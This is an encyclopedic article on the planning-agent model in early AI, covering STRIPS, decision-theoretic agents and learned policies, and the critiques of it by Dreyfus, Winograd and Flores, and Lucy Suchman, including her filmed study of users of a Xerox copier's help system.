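# Situated action and embodied critiques of the planning agent in AI

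## The planning agent in early AI and decision theory

Artificial intelligence (AI) took shape as a research field in the 1950s, and for about three decades most of its researchers shared a view of intelligent action, the planning model. In this model, an agent has a goal and an internal representation of the world. It acts by using the representation to plan a series of steps that would reach the goal, and then carrying them out.

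From the 1960s onwards, critics argued that people do not act like the planning agent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that skilled people mostly act without following rules. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman introduced the term "situated action" to describe action as a response to particular circumstances, in which a plan is one resource among others and does not determine what a person does. Feminist scholars of computing and dissident AI researchers such as Philip Agre and Rodney Brooks objected to the idea of a reasoner that has no body and stands outside the world it reasons about. Researchers have since used these arguments in work on military targeting, algorithmic accountability and AI safety.

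The model that the critics attacked came from psychology and computing. People often confuse it with decision theory, a second account of goal-directed agents that came from economics and statistics.

### Plans after behaviourism

Behaviourists dominated American psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. They explained behaviour by links between stimulus and response and distrusted talk of minds because nobody can observe one. Their opponents thought that an animal's response depends on an inner picture of its surroundings. Edward Tolman compared a rat's brain to a control room in which incoming signals become a rough map. Edwin Guthrie objected that such a theory leaves the rat "buried in thought", because a map of where the food is does not make the rat move.

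George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram sided with Tolman in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. But in its opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, they conceded Guthrie's point that something had to bridge the gap from knowledge to action, and they proposed that a Plan did. The psychologist Lois Bloom dates psychology's modern cognitive outlook from this book.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram define a Plan, which they capitalize, as a "hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order in which the organism carries out a sequence of operations (quoted in Suchman 1985, *Plans and Situated Actions*). It is hierarchical because large items contain smaller ones. For example, dealing with the post includes answering a letter, which includes finding a stamp. A creature is executing a Plan when that Plan controls the sequence of its operations, and an intention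 is the unfinished part of a Plan already under way. They wrote that a Plan is essentially to an organism what a program is to a computer.

The book held that a structure inside the organism controls the order of events, but it allowed plans to be vague and to be corrected along the way. In the opening chapter, somebody brushing their teeth decides to answer letters after lunch. The decision only names an activity, and the person works out the details when the time comes. The book's basic unit of behaviour was a feedback loop: test, operate, test again, exit. A person driving in a nail checks whether the head is flush, strikes, checks again, and stops once it is flush.

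The comparison with programs explains much of the model's appeal. Purposes had seemed unscientific because goals lie in the future and intentions cannot be observed. But a program can have a goal that its designer can print out, and the designer can trace how that goal affects each step. Miller, Galanter and Pribram went further and regarded a program that simulates some of an organism's behaviour as a theory of the Plan behind that behaviour. This gave psychologists something they could run and compare with a human subject. However, different programs can produce the same behaviour, so a successful simulation shows only that a Plan of this kind could have produced it.

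### Means-ends search

In *GPS* (1961), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their program, the General Problem Solver, as a simulation of human thought. Using a method called means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operator (an available action) that tends to reduce that difference. If the operator cannot be used yet, making it usable becomes a subgoal, which the program treats in the same way.

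This procedure is meant to avoid trying every possible sequence of actions. If ten actions are possible at every stage, there are 100,000 different sequences of five actions. A program that considers only actions relevant to some outstanding difference may examine just a handful, but it may also miss a solution because the actions involved seemed irrelevant.

### STRIPS and its operators

The best-known planning program, STRIPS, grew out of robot research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described its design while they were still building it, and published an account of it the next year (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). The program made plans for Shakey, a robot that moved through a few rooms and pushed boxes.

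STRIPS holds a world model, which is a set of statements in formal logic: the robot is at place a, box B is at place b. It describes each operator by a name and three further items:

- the preconditions, which must hold in the model before the operator can apply;
- the add list, containing the statements that become true when it applies;
- the delete list, containing the statements that the program can no longer count on.

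Moving the robot from a to c therefore adds "the robot is at c" and deletes "the robot is at a". The program treats every statement the operator does not affect as unchanged. The designers used this convention to avoid the frame problem, the problem of stating or working out what an action leaves unchanged.

Nilsson and Fikes also separated an operator from its routine. The routine is the code that turns the robot's wheels, and the operator describes what the routine achieves. The program plans using only these descriptions.

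An office task shows how the parts fit together. Somebody wants double-sided copies of a bound document. Suppose that the copier prints on both sides only when loose sheets pass through its feeder, and that the feeder draws them across the same glass on which a book would lie. The book cannot go through the feeder, so the user must first copy its pages onto loose sheets. At the start the user is holding the book, the glass is clear and the feeder is empty. A designer could describe the available actions like this:

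| Operator | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place book | book in hand; glass clear | book on glass | book in hand; glass clear |
| Copy pages | book on glass | loose sheets in tray | (nothing) |
| Load feeder | loose sheets in tray; feeder empty | sheets in feeder | loose sheets in tray; feeder empty |
| Remove book | book on glass | book in hand; glass clear | book on glass |
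| Copy both sides | sheets in feeder; glass clear | double-sided copies | (nothing) |

A planner in the style of STRIPS would then proceed as follows.

1. The goal, "double-sided copies", does not hold in the starting model. Only *copy both sides* has it on its add list. Of that operator's two preconditions the clear glass already holds, and the sheets in the feeder are missing.
2. *Load feeder* would supply them, but it needs loose sheets. *Copy pages* would supply those, but it needs the book on the glass. *Place book* would put it there, and its preconditions hold.
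3. The planner applies *place book*, *copy pages* and *load feeder* to its model in that order, adding and deleting statements each time.
4. It returns to *copy both sides* and finds a new obstacle. The sheets are in the feeder, but *place book* deleted "glass clear". *Remove book* restores it.
5. *Copy both sides* now applies, and the goal holds in the resulting model.

The finished plan has five steps: place book, copy pages, load feeder, remove book, copy both sides. The whole search took place in the model, before anyone touched the copier, and execution consists of running the matching routines. The plan does not include turning the pages, pressing the spine flat or noticing a crooked copy, which are left to whatever routine carries out "copy pages".

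A plan of this kind is only as good as the descriptions the program built it from. The 1970 note contains an example of this, though it does not remark on it. The robot must get box B to place k and move box C away from place c. The program's plan is to go to C, push C to place b, and then push B from b to k. Box B is still at b when C arrives. The model has a rule that one object cannot be in two places, but no rule against two objects being in the same place. The plan works if a "place" is large enough to hold both boxes, but the boxes collide if it is only the size of one.

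Fikes and Nilsson recalled in a retrospective that research on automatic planning concentrated for many years on this simple formulation and often took over the STRIPS framework itself. Allen, Hendler and Tate (1990) put GPS and STRIPS together in a chapter called "Beginnings" in their collection *Readings in Planning*. Fikes also used the scheme in a computerized help system he designed for a large Xerox photocopier, the machine that Suchman went on to study. As Suchman describes it, the system stored each copying job as a series of steps with preconditions. It checked backward from the last step until it found what was missing, so a user who returned for a second set of copies did not have to sit through instructions for steps whose results were still in place.

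### When execution goes wrong

The builders of planning programs knew that actions would not always go as planned. A companion program, PLANEX, monitored the execution of Shakey's plans. According to Suchman, it treated each planned move as completed and added a margin of error to its estimate of the robot's position each time. When the accumulated error grew large enough, the program had a camera take a new reading.

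Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, a later SRI system described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, instructed a human apprentice in tasks such as repairing equipment. It prompted the apprentice to report whether each step had worked, and it could resume planning from any point if something unexpected happened. NOAH also left steps unordered where the order did not matter. In the copying example, *load feeder* and *remove book* can be done in either order, so a planner has no reason to fix their order early.

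These programs make it unfair to describe the planning model as blind execution. But surprises still counted as either errors in the agent's model of the world or departures from the plan, and the remedy was to correct the model or repair the plan.

### The agent in decision theory

Decision theory describes an agent by what it chooses. It represents the ways the world may be as states and the agent's options as actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

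A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the agent may face. A reward is a number that scores a single step. In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. When the outcome is a course of events, its utility is often the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less.

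For a single choice the expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states that might follow. In words: multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, and add up.

Suppose the person at the copier cares only about time, so utility is minus the number of minutes spent. The feeder takes 5 minutes if it works and 30 if it jams, while feeding the sheets by hand always takes 12. With crisp paper the chance of a jam is 10 per cent, and the feeder's expected utility is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−30) = −7.5, which is higher than the −12 for feeding by hand. With crumpled paper the chance of a jam is 40 per cent and the feeder's expected utility falls to −15, which makes feeding by hand better, so the best policy is to look at the paper before choosing.

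Expected utility theory leaves open how an agent arrives at its choices. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a result that later coherence arguments about AI draw on. Such an agent could make its choices by calculation, by habit or by looking them up in a table. Miller, Galanter and Pribram, by contrast, made a claim about what happens inside the organism.

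### Executing a plan and maximizing utility

A STRIPS-style plan is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses before it starts, whereas a policy maps situations to actions. If the paper turns out to be crumpled, an agent following a STRIPS-style plan still has "load feeder" as its next step until a monitoring program intervenes. A utility maximizer following a policy feeds the sheets by hand, and it has no fixed sequence to depart from. It may look as though it is improvising from start to finish.

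What the agent wants also differs. A STRIPS goal is either satisfied or not. The 1970 design cannot represent that one route to the goal is quicker or that a half-finished job is better than none, and it attaches no probabilities to an operator's effects.

If the effects of actions are certain and the agent knows the starting state, a policy has no practical advantage over a fixed sequence of actions, because the best policy produces a single sequence that the agent could write down beforehand. When outcomes depend on chance, the best policy does at least as well as the best fixed sequence, because a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores what the agent observes. The best policy does better whenever a possible observation would change the right action.

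Plans have the advantage of requiring far fewer decisions than complete policies. Twenty facts that may each be true or false yield more than a million possible states, and a complete policy must specify an action for every state, while a five-step plan specifies only five actions. Much later work lies between these extremes. Nilsson and Fikes already hoped to generate plans with loops and conditional branches, and a plan with a branch for every contingency would be a policy. A program that makes a new plan after every action also behaves much like a policy. Agre later complained that "planning" had become an elastic word, and this range of meanings helps explain why.

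Evidence that people abandon or rework their plans counts against the claim that plans control action, but not against the utility maximizer, for whom abandoning a plan may be the best choice. An objection to the representation itself applies to the utility maximizer too. Before the formula can be applied to the copier, someone must decide that crumpled paper is a difference worth recording and that minutes are what matter, and the theory doesn't specify how to make either decision.

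### Learned policies

In many current systems, nobody writes the operators or the policy by hand. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs fit the training data. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to higher reward more likely in similar situations.

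A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. It is a policy in the technical sense, because it gives a probability for each possible next fragment after any text it receives. Developers turn it into a language-model agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. The agent can also write a numbered plan before it begins. The model then produces each action from text that includes the plan and the results of all its earlier actions.

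## Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores on rules, skill and background

Before a planner such as STRIPS can start, someone has to describe the world to it in separate statements and decide which of them matter. Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not experience the world as a set of such statements, and that a program limited to them could never match people's everyday intelligence.

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), his students told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organization where his brother Stuart worked, then hired him to assess Newell and Simon's research. RAND released his hostile report over their objections.

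### The report for RAND

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described how work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition repeatedly had early success with simple tasks and then stagnated. Programs did well when they could try the possibilities one by one, but stalled when the possibilities multiplied too fast. He thought people avoid this difficulty altogether.

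Dreyfus's main example was chess. In a transcript that Simon had quoted, a player thinking aloud first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking one piece after another. He concluded that the rest of the board affects what a player notices, even though the player never considers it item by item.

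Simon or his supporters could answer that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if the unconscious search were fast and accurate, there would be no reason for it to stop at the rook and for a slow conscious search to take over. But a quick, rough process might well pick out candidates for a slower one to check, and both could be computations.

Dreyfus saw a worse problem outside formal games. Someone betting on a horse race looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program that examines every possibly relevant fact never finishes, and one that excludes some in advance will sometimes miss the one that matters. People miss such facts too, but Dreyfus claimed that they remain open to noticing them without going through a list.

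### Four assumptions

The 1965 report attributed to AI researchers a single assumption that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. Dreyfus (1972) divided this assumption into four in *What Computers Can't Do*.

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using some equivalent of on/off switches. Dreyfus pointed out that the brain is not necessarily digital just because neurons fire in an all-or-nothing way. If the rate of firing carries the information, the brain works like an analogue device, which represents quantities by continuous physical variables. Even a digital brain might be a randomly connected network that follows no program. The historian Daniel Crevier later observed that few AI researchers still held the biological assumption by the early 1970s, so Dreyfus's argument against it mattered little.

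Dreyfus used the term "psychological assumption" for the view that the mind operates on pieces of information according to formal rules. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver with the remarks of a person solving the same logic problem, and reported a complete explanation with five exceptions. In one exception, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which nothing in the program corresponded to. Dreyfus accused them of circular reasoning because they could treat the exceptions as minor only if they already knew that thinking works like a program, and their evidence for that was the programs.

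He also attacked the claim by Miller, Galanter and Pribram that a complete description of behaviour should be able to serve as a set of instructions. Suppose you ask someone to pick out a red square from an array of shapes. You could tell them to count the sides, and perhaps how to recognize a side, but it is hard to say what instructions you could give for telling red from blue. Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that people follow unconscious instructions to do this, any more than planets solve differential equations to stay in orbit. His argument shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter, because people cannot reliably report what their brains do unconsciously.

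The epistemological assumption is weaker. It holds that rules can describe all orderly behaviour, whether or not people use those rules, and that a computer can reproduce the behaviour by following them. A cyclist stays upright by steering along curves whose sharpness depends on speed. An engineer can write down the formula for those curves without supposing that the cyclist knows it. Brey explains that AI could succeed on the epistemological assumption even if the psychological one were false.

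Dreyfus objected that a theory of what people can do does not explain how they do it in a particular situation. Linguists had found rules for which sentences are grammatical, but a listener in a conversation about promising authors can understand "the idea is in the pen" while recognizing that the phrase is odd. Dreyfus doubted that rules could cover every way of breaking the rules and still being understood. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he thought the calculation hopelessly large. Such a computer would be processing information about chemistry, which was not what AI researchers were proposing.

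The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of facts independent of one another. The MIT researcher Marvin Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dreyfus replied that even recognizing a chair draws on the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired, and that none of these can be understood in isolation either. He made a similar point against John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who had used "being at home" as an example of a fact about a situation. A person can be at home while out in the back garden, but not while standing in a house they have bought and not yet moved into.

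Brey notes that the psychological and epistemological assumptions often rest on the ontological one. If the world does not consist of separate, context-free elements, context-free rules are unlikely to capture it.

### The regress of rules

Dreyfus took his best-known argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. It starts from the view he rejects and runs as follows.

1. Suppose that all orderly behaviour consists in following rules.
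2. A rule applies only in some circumstances, so whoever follows it must recognize those circumstances.
3. Recognizing them correctly is itself orderly behaviour, so it must consist in following a further rule.
4. The further rule also applies only in some circumstances, and so on without end.
5. People do act, and nobody works through an endless series of rules first.
6. Therefore people at some point apply a rule without using another rule to do so, and the supposition is false.

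A person at a copier who follows the rule "if the paper is crumpled, feed it by hand" has to judge whether a slight crease counts. An office manual could define "crumpled" as having a fold longer than two centimetres, but then somebody has to judge what counts as a fold.

Both sides agreed that the regress of rules must stop somewhere. For Dreyfus it stops when the meaning of the rule is obvious in the situation, given what the person is trying to do. For a computer scientist it stops at the machine's direct physical response to its input, such as a hole in a punched card. The machine needs no rule for reading the hole, much as a herring gull chick needs none for pecking at a red spot. Dreyfus found it implausible that fixed triggers of this kind underlie human conduct, but he admitted that a full refutation would have to show that the world does not break down into such determinate data.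 The regress therefore rules out the idea that every rule is applied by following another rule, but leaves open whether it ends in a mechanism or a human skill.

### Background, body and concern

Dreyfus based his account of what rules ultimately depend on on the work of two philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from how people experience the world. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger argued that people ordinarily deal with things by using them. A hammer makes sense to a carpenter at work as part of a workshop, with nails, boards and something to build, and because the carpenter cares about getting it built. The carpenter does not first perceive an object of a certain weight and then assign it a function. Dreyfus used the word "background" for the unstated practices, skills and concerns against which rules and statements make sense. He held that nobody could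 turn all of it into a list of facts, because people need a background to understand any fact.

Dreyfus took from Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) the idea that the body supplies much of this understanding. A person reaching for a cup adjusts their hand to it without working out its measurements, and a room looks different to somebody who can cross it and sit down. Dreyfus mentioned this view in a footnote in 1965 and declined to defend it, but gave it a chapter of his 1972 book. According to the book's preface by Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, Dreyfus concluded that digital computers are limited more by lacking a body than by lacking a mind. Dreyfus did not rule out an artificial agent made of components sufficiently like those of a human being.

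Concern determines what is relevant. Dreyfus observed in the 1965 report that some needs begin as a vague dissatisfaction, and that people discover what they wanted when something relieves it. A programmer cannot specify such a need as a goal in advance. This objection is stronger against a planner, which requires a stated goal, than against expected utility theory, which does not require the agent to know its own utilities.

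### Five stages of skill

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus set out a positive theory in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that people start with rules and leave them behind as they gain experience. Learning to drive was one of their examples:

- A novice changes gear at fixed speeds and keeps a fixed distance from the car in front, whatever the traffic.
- An advanced beginner also goes by things that nobody can define precisely, such as the sound of the engine.
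- A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan. Someone in a hurry picks the fastest route, follows other cars more closely and ignores the scenery.
- A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
- An expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator by the right amount.

On this account, the planning model describes someone halfway through learning a skill. Experts act competently without deliberating or following rules, which Dreyfus later called skilled coping. The brothers accepted that experts deliberate when the stakes are high and there is time, but thought that experts then examine their intuitions rather than return to the beginner's rules.

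Part of their evidence came from flight instructors who taught trainees a fixed order for scanning the instruments. Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements and found that the instructors did not follow that order themselves. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

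Later experiments are less favourable. Adding numbers occupies verbal memory, which chess may not need much. Robbins, Baddeley and colleagues (1996), in *Working Memory in Chess*, found that repeating a word aloud did little harm to players' choice of moves, but tasks that occupied spatial memory or general attention worsened the choices of strong and weak players alike. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, compared the move players first favoured with their final choice. Experts chose significantly better moves after thinking longer, even on easy problems.

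Simon also had a rival explanation of fluency. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), he and William Chase reported that a master who saw a position for five seconds could rebuild it far better than a beginner if it came from a real game, but had almost no advantage if the pieces were placed at random. Simon inferred that experts store many thousands of familiar patterns and recognize them quickly, which a program could also do. Both theories predict that experts will often see a good move at once, so observing this doesn't favor either theory. The evidence supports the Dreyfus brothers' claim that experts stop consulting the rules they learned as beginners. It does not show that experts stop deliberating, and there is little evidence that learners pass through five distinct stages.

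### Winograd and Flores

Terry Winograd had built one of the programs that seemed to answer Dreyfus's criticisms of AI. SHRDLU, which he finished at MIT around 1970, controlled a robot arm in a simulated world of coloured blocks. It resolved pronouns, made plans and explained its actions. A user could type an instruction to pick up a block, then ask why the program had moved another one first.

Winograd then tried to go beyond blocks. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, he and Daniel Bobrow worked on a general language for representing knowledge, but they ran into more and more difficulties. SHRDLU had worked because Winograd had decided beforehand everything a word could refer to. In the 1979 edition of his book, Dreyfus objected that a world of blocks is not a small piece of the everyday world that a programmer could extend bit by bit. Winograd came to agree, partly through discussions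 with Dreyfus and partly through Fernando Flores, who introduced him to Heidegger's work. Flores, a former finance minister of Chile, had spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup.

Winograd and Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) includes a short exchange in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true, but useless to someone who is thirsty. Winograd and Flores concluded that the meaning of "water" depends on what the speakers are doing, and that no definition written in advance will cover every case.

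Winograd and Flores took the idea of breakdown from Heidegger. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had described hammering as a feedback loop, but Winograd and Flores held that a person hammering smoothly is not aware of the hammer as an object. The person becomes aware of it and thinks about its properties only when something goes wrong, such as the head coming loose or the nail bending. Similarly, a copier's feeder is just part of making copies until it jams. A designer who represents a task as objects and properties is therefore anticipating certain breakdowns, and the program cannot recognize any others. A monitoring program such as PLANEX has the same limitation because it works within the same description.

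Winograd and Flores also argued that language is primarily a way of making commitments. They built on speech act theory, in which saying "I'll do it by Friday" is itself the act of promising. In what they called a conversation for action, one person makes a request, and the other promises, declines or makes a counter-offer. Someone who promises later reports that the work is finished, and the requester declares whether it is satisfactory. They thought computers could help people keep track of such conversations, and Flores's company sold a program for this called the Coordinator. Suchman later attacked its fixed categories. But Winograd and Flores denied that a computer could understand language, because it cannot take on a commitment and answer for it. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a machine will use words badly.

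### The replies and the failed predictions

Early replies to Dreyfus were often personal. Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, ridiculed him in the memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for suggesting that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert also made the more serious charge that whenever Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm might do something, he concluded that no algorithm could. This charge fits much of the 1965 report, in which Dreyfus moved quickly from the failures of particular programs to the limits of digital computers, but not the regress of rules, which does not depend on how good the programs of the day were.

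McCarthy's writings contain an answer to the complaint that he confused a human situation with a physical state. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, but added that nobody could ever describe one completely, so a program would only have some facts about it. McCarthy later worked on forms of logic that let a program assume things are normal unless it learns otherwise, so that a rule need not list all its exceptions. These methods shorten the list, but a programmer still has to decide which kinds of abnormality the program can represent, and Dreyfus doubted anyone could do that in advance.

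Dreyfus was right about the timing. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. None of this had happened by 1967, although Dreyfus conceded that psychologists were moving in the direction Simon expected.

Dreyfus's own forecasts about chess fared badly. In 1965 he reported that no program could play even amateur chess and that the best-known one had lost to a ten-year-old. He accepted that a machine could in principle calculate chess completely, but he thought any program that cut down the search would discard some winning combinations, so people would always be able to win some games that machines could not. In 1967 he lost to MIT's program Mac Hack in a game that Papert had arranged. IBM's Deep Blue beat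 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today no human player can compete with the best programs. Deep Blue's victory shows that counting out alternatives, which Dreyfus expected to fail, was enough to beat the best human player. It does not show that people play this way, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

By 1988 Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories had built a robot that could beat some human players at ping-pong. Dreyfus had also listed translation and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns among the tasks for which no kind of digital program would work, and had joked that machines able to read a printed book were receding over the horizon. Digital computers now translate, recognize such patterns and read printed books. Most of the programs that do this learned from examples and belong to the tradition of simulating neurons, which Dreyfus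 and Dreyfus later contrasted with the manipulation of symbols. They refute his claim that such tasks would need a non-digital machine, but they are weaker evidence against his view that nobody could write down the rules.

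## Suchman on plans and situated action

Dreyfus argued mainly from philosophy and from the failures of particular programs. Lucy Suchman added film of people struggling with a machine whose designers had relied on the planning model. She was a doctoral student in anthropology at Berkeley, with Dreyfus on her thesis committee, and did her research at Xerox's centre in Palo Alto. *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021) traces the project to her surprise at hearing computer scientists describe machines as interactive, a word she associated with face-to-face conversation. She decided to take the word seriously and compare how people deal with a machine to how they deal with each other. Xerox issued her thesis as a report in 1985, and she published it as a book in 1987.

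### The claim about plans

Suchman made a different claim about each stage of an action:

- Beforehand, a plan is vague, because nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which they will carry it out. She considered this useful, since people can decide to go to work without deciding how to deal with everything that might happen on the way.
- During the action, the plan is a resource that people consult along with what they find around them.
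- Afterwards, people describe what they did as if they had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising.

Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the ground. The traveller still has to work out which line on the map is the path in front of them, and nobody can learn how to do that from the map alone.

Suchman held that people make and use plans, but she rejected Miller, Galanter and Pribram's proposal that a plan is a program that produces behaviour. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, complains that prominent AI researchers, including Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, took her to be offering situated action as an alternative to planning, which made her easy to refute. Some of her own sentences encouraged this reading, such as her statement that plans belong to people's reasoning about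 action and are not the mechanism that generates it.

Suchman had several reasons for rejecting that proposal. A driver who brakes because a child has run into the road does so on purpose, but without having formed a plan beforehand. A theorist who supposes that the driver had an unconscious plan could suppose the same about a reflex, and could then no longer distinguish deliberate actions from involuntary ones. Suchman also argued, with an example from the AI researcher James Allen, that an observer cannot predict what somebody will do just from knowing what they intend. Turning on a light usually means flipping a switch, but it can mean tightening the bulb or, in an old house, hitting the wall.

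Defenders of planning can reply that a plan may be a sketch, with smaller plans filling in the details when the time comes. But the smaller plans also leave details open, so the same question arises about them. Like Dreyfus's regress of rules, this argument does not show what finally settles the details. Suchman admitted this, and called the way people fit their actions to a particular context "the outstanding problem".

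### Indexicality

Suchman took her approach from ethnomethodology, a field begun by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Ethnomethodologists study the practical methods people use to make their actions intelligible to one another. Sociologists had usually explained orderly behaviour by norms that people absorb and obey. Garfinkel objected that this explanation leaves out the work people do to recognize what situation they are in and to show others what they are doing.

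Language is indexical, meaning that what it conveys depends on the occasion of its use. Philosophers usually apply the term to words such as "I", "here" and "now", but ethnomethodologists extend it to all language in use. Garfinkel asked his students to write down a conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. He kept asking for more precision until the students gave up, because every explanation they wrote needed explaining in turn. Suchman concluded that shared understanding does not rest on a fixed stock of background facts that a programmer could list. A designer might answer that a program needs only enough of the list to do its job. For a photocopier, that would mean enough to make sense of an instruction such as "Place all of your originals" in the feeder, where the number of pages "all" refers to depends entirely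 on the pile in the user's hand.

Garfinkel also showed how readily people find meaning where there is none. He had students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, whose answers were random. The students found sensible advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. They treated each answer as evidence of what the counsellor had in mind, then used this supposed intention to interpret the next one.

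### Conversation and repair

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson had applied a similar approach to recordings of ordinary talk, founding the field of conversation analysis. They found that people interpret a remark partly by its position in the conversation. If one person asks "Are you coming?" and another answers "I gotta work", the reply counts as a refusal, although it does not mention coming. Silence after a question also means something, because the listener should have answered.

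Conversation analysts use "repair" for the ways speakers notice and correct misunderstandings. In one medical consultation that Suchman quotes, a doctor asked whether a patient had ever had palpitations. The patient said no, and added that their feet were not painful but sometimes swelled. The doctor saw from this that the patient had misunderstood the word, and explained it. Suchman argued that conversation succeeds because people can correct misunderstandings as they arise, rather than because they predict each other accurately. But they can only do so if they have some access to what the other person says and does.

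### The photocopier and its users

Xerox competed by adding functions to its copiers, but Duguid recalls that customers used only a few of them. Suchman first spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of a large copier that people had called "too complicated". The users were visibly confused, and Suchman was too, which convinced her that she needed a video record.

She then studied the same copier with the computerized help system that Fikes had designed. The user answered on-screen questions about the original and the copies they wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan and displayed the instructions one step at a time. The designers assumed that a user who followed the instructions was carrying out the plan. The program moved on when the user made a selection on the screen or sensors detected a change, such as a closed cover or paper in a tray.

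Suchman filmed people using this system for the first time. She gave them tasks she had seen cause trouble in offices and then left them alone. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because partners explain to each other what they think is going on. The thesis does not give the number of users or sessions. Its excerpts are labelled with eight tape numbers, but in two cases the same dialogue appears under two different numbers, so they probably come from about six tapes.

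The users' trouble was not a sign of low intelligence or ignorance of computers. Duguid reports that the two men in the best-known video from this research were a computational linguist at the centre and Allen Newell, who had written the General Problem Solver with Simon.

Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns. The first contained what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, such as reading aloud, pointing and asking each other questions. The second contained the few actions it could detect. The third recorded what the machine did that the users could see, and the fourth gave the designer's reasons for that response. The two middle columns contained everything that passed between the users and the machine, and a reader could use the outer two to compare the users' understanding of the exchange with the designer's reasons for the machine's responses.

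### The wrong cover

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. As in the office task described earlier, they first had to copy its pages onto loose sheets. To do this, they had to pull a latch, raise the automatic feeder to uncover the glass, place the document face down and slide a small cover over it to shield their eyes from the light. They mistook the whole raised assembly for the "document cover". The table shows two excerpts from the same tape of the pair, in Suchman's four columns.

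| What the users said and did | What the machine detected | What the display showed next | The designer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They raise the feeder. | Feeder raised | Place the original on the glass; slide the document cover left until it latches. | The user can now reach the glass. |
| One reads this aloud, checks the diagram and decides that the raised assembly is the cover. The other starts to close it, but points out that the instruction mentions the left. | Nothing | No change | None |
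| They push the assembly down. | Feeder lowered | Pull the latch; raise the feeder. | Nobody can copy a book with the feeder down. |
| They take this for the next step. One laughs about having "just banged it down" without sliding anything. | Nothing | No change | None |
| Later, they reread the instruction to raise the feeder, decide that they have already followed it, and follow it again. | Feeder raised | Place the original on the glass; slide the document cover left. | The user can now reach the glass. |
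| They go back over the wording, find the real cover and slide it across. | Document cover closed | Press the Start button. | The original should now be in position. |

The program responded correctly to every change it detected. When the users lowered the feeder, they undid a step the plan required, so the program displayed the instruction for that step again. But people rarely repeat an instruction word for word after the listener has responded, unless something has gone wrong. The users did not notice the repetition at first, because in conversation a new instruction implies that the last action was satisfactory.

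Other users did notice it, but interpreted it differently. One pair wondered whether they had to describe the whole job again. Another waited, thinking the machine would now make the copy by itself. When nothing happened, they decided they must have placed the document badly on the glass and that the machine wanted them to place it again. The machine could not detect how the document lay. Like Garfinkel's students, they had found a sensible intention behind a response that did not depend on what they thought it did.

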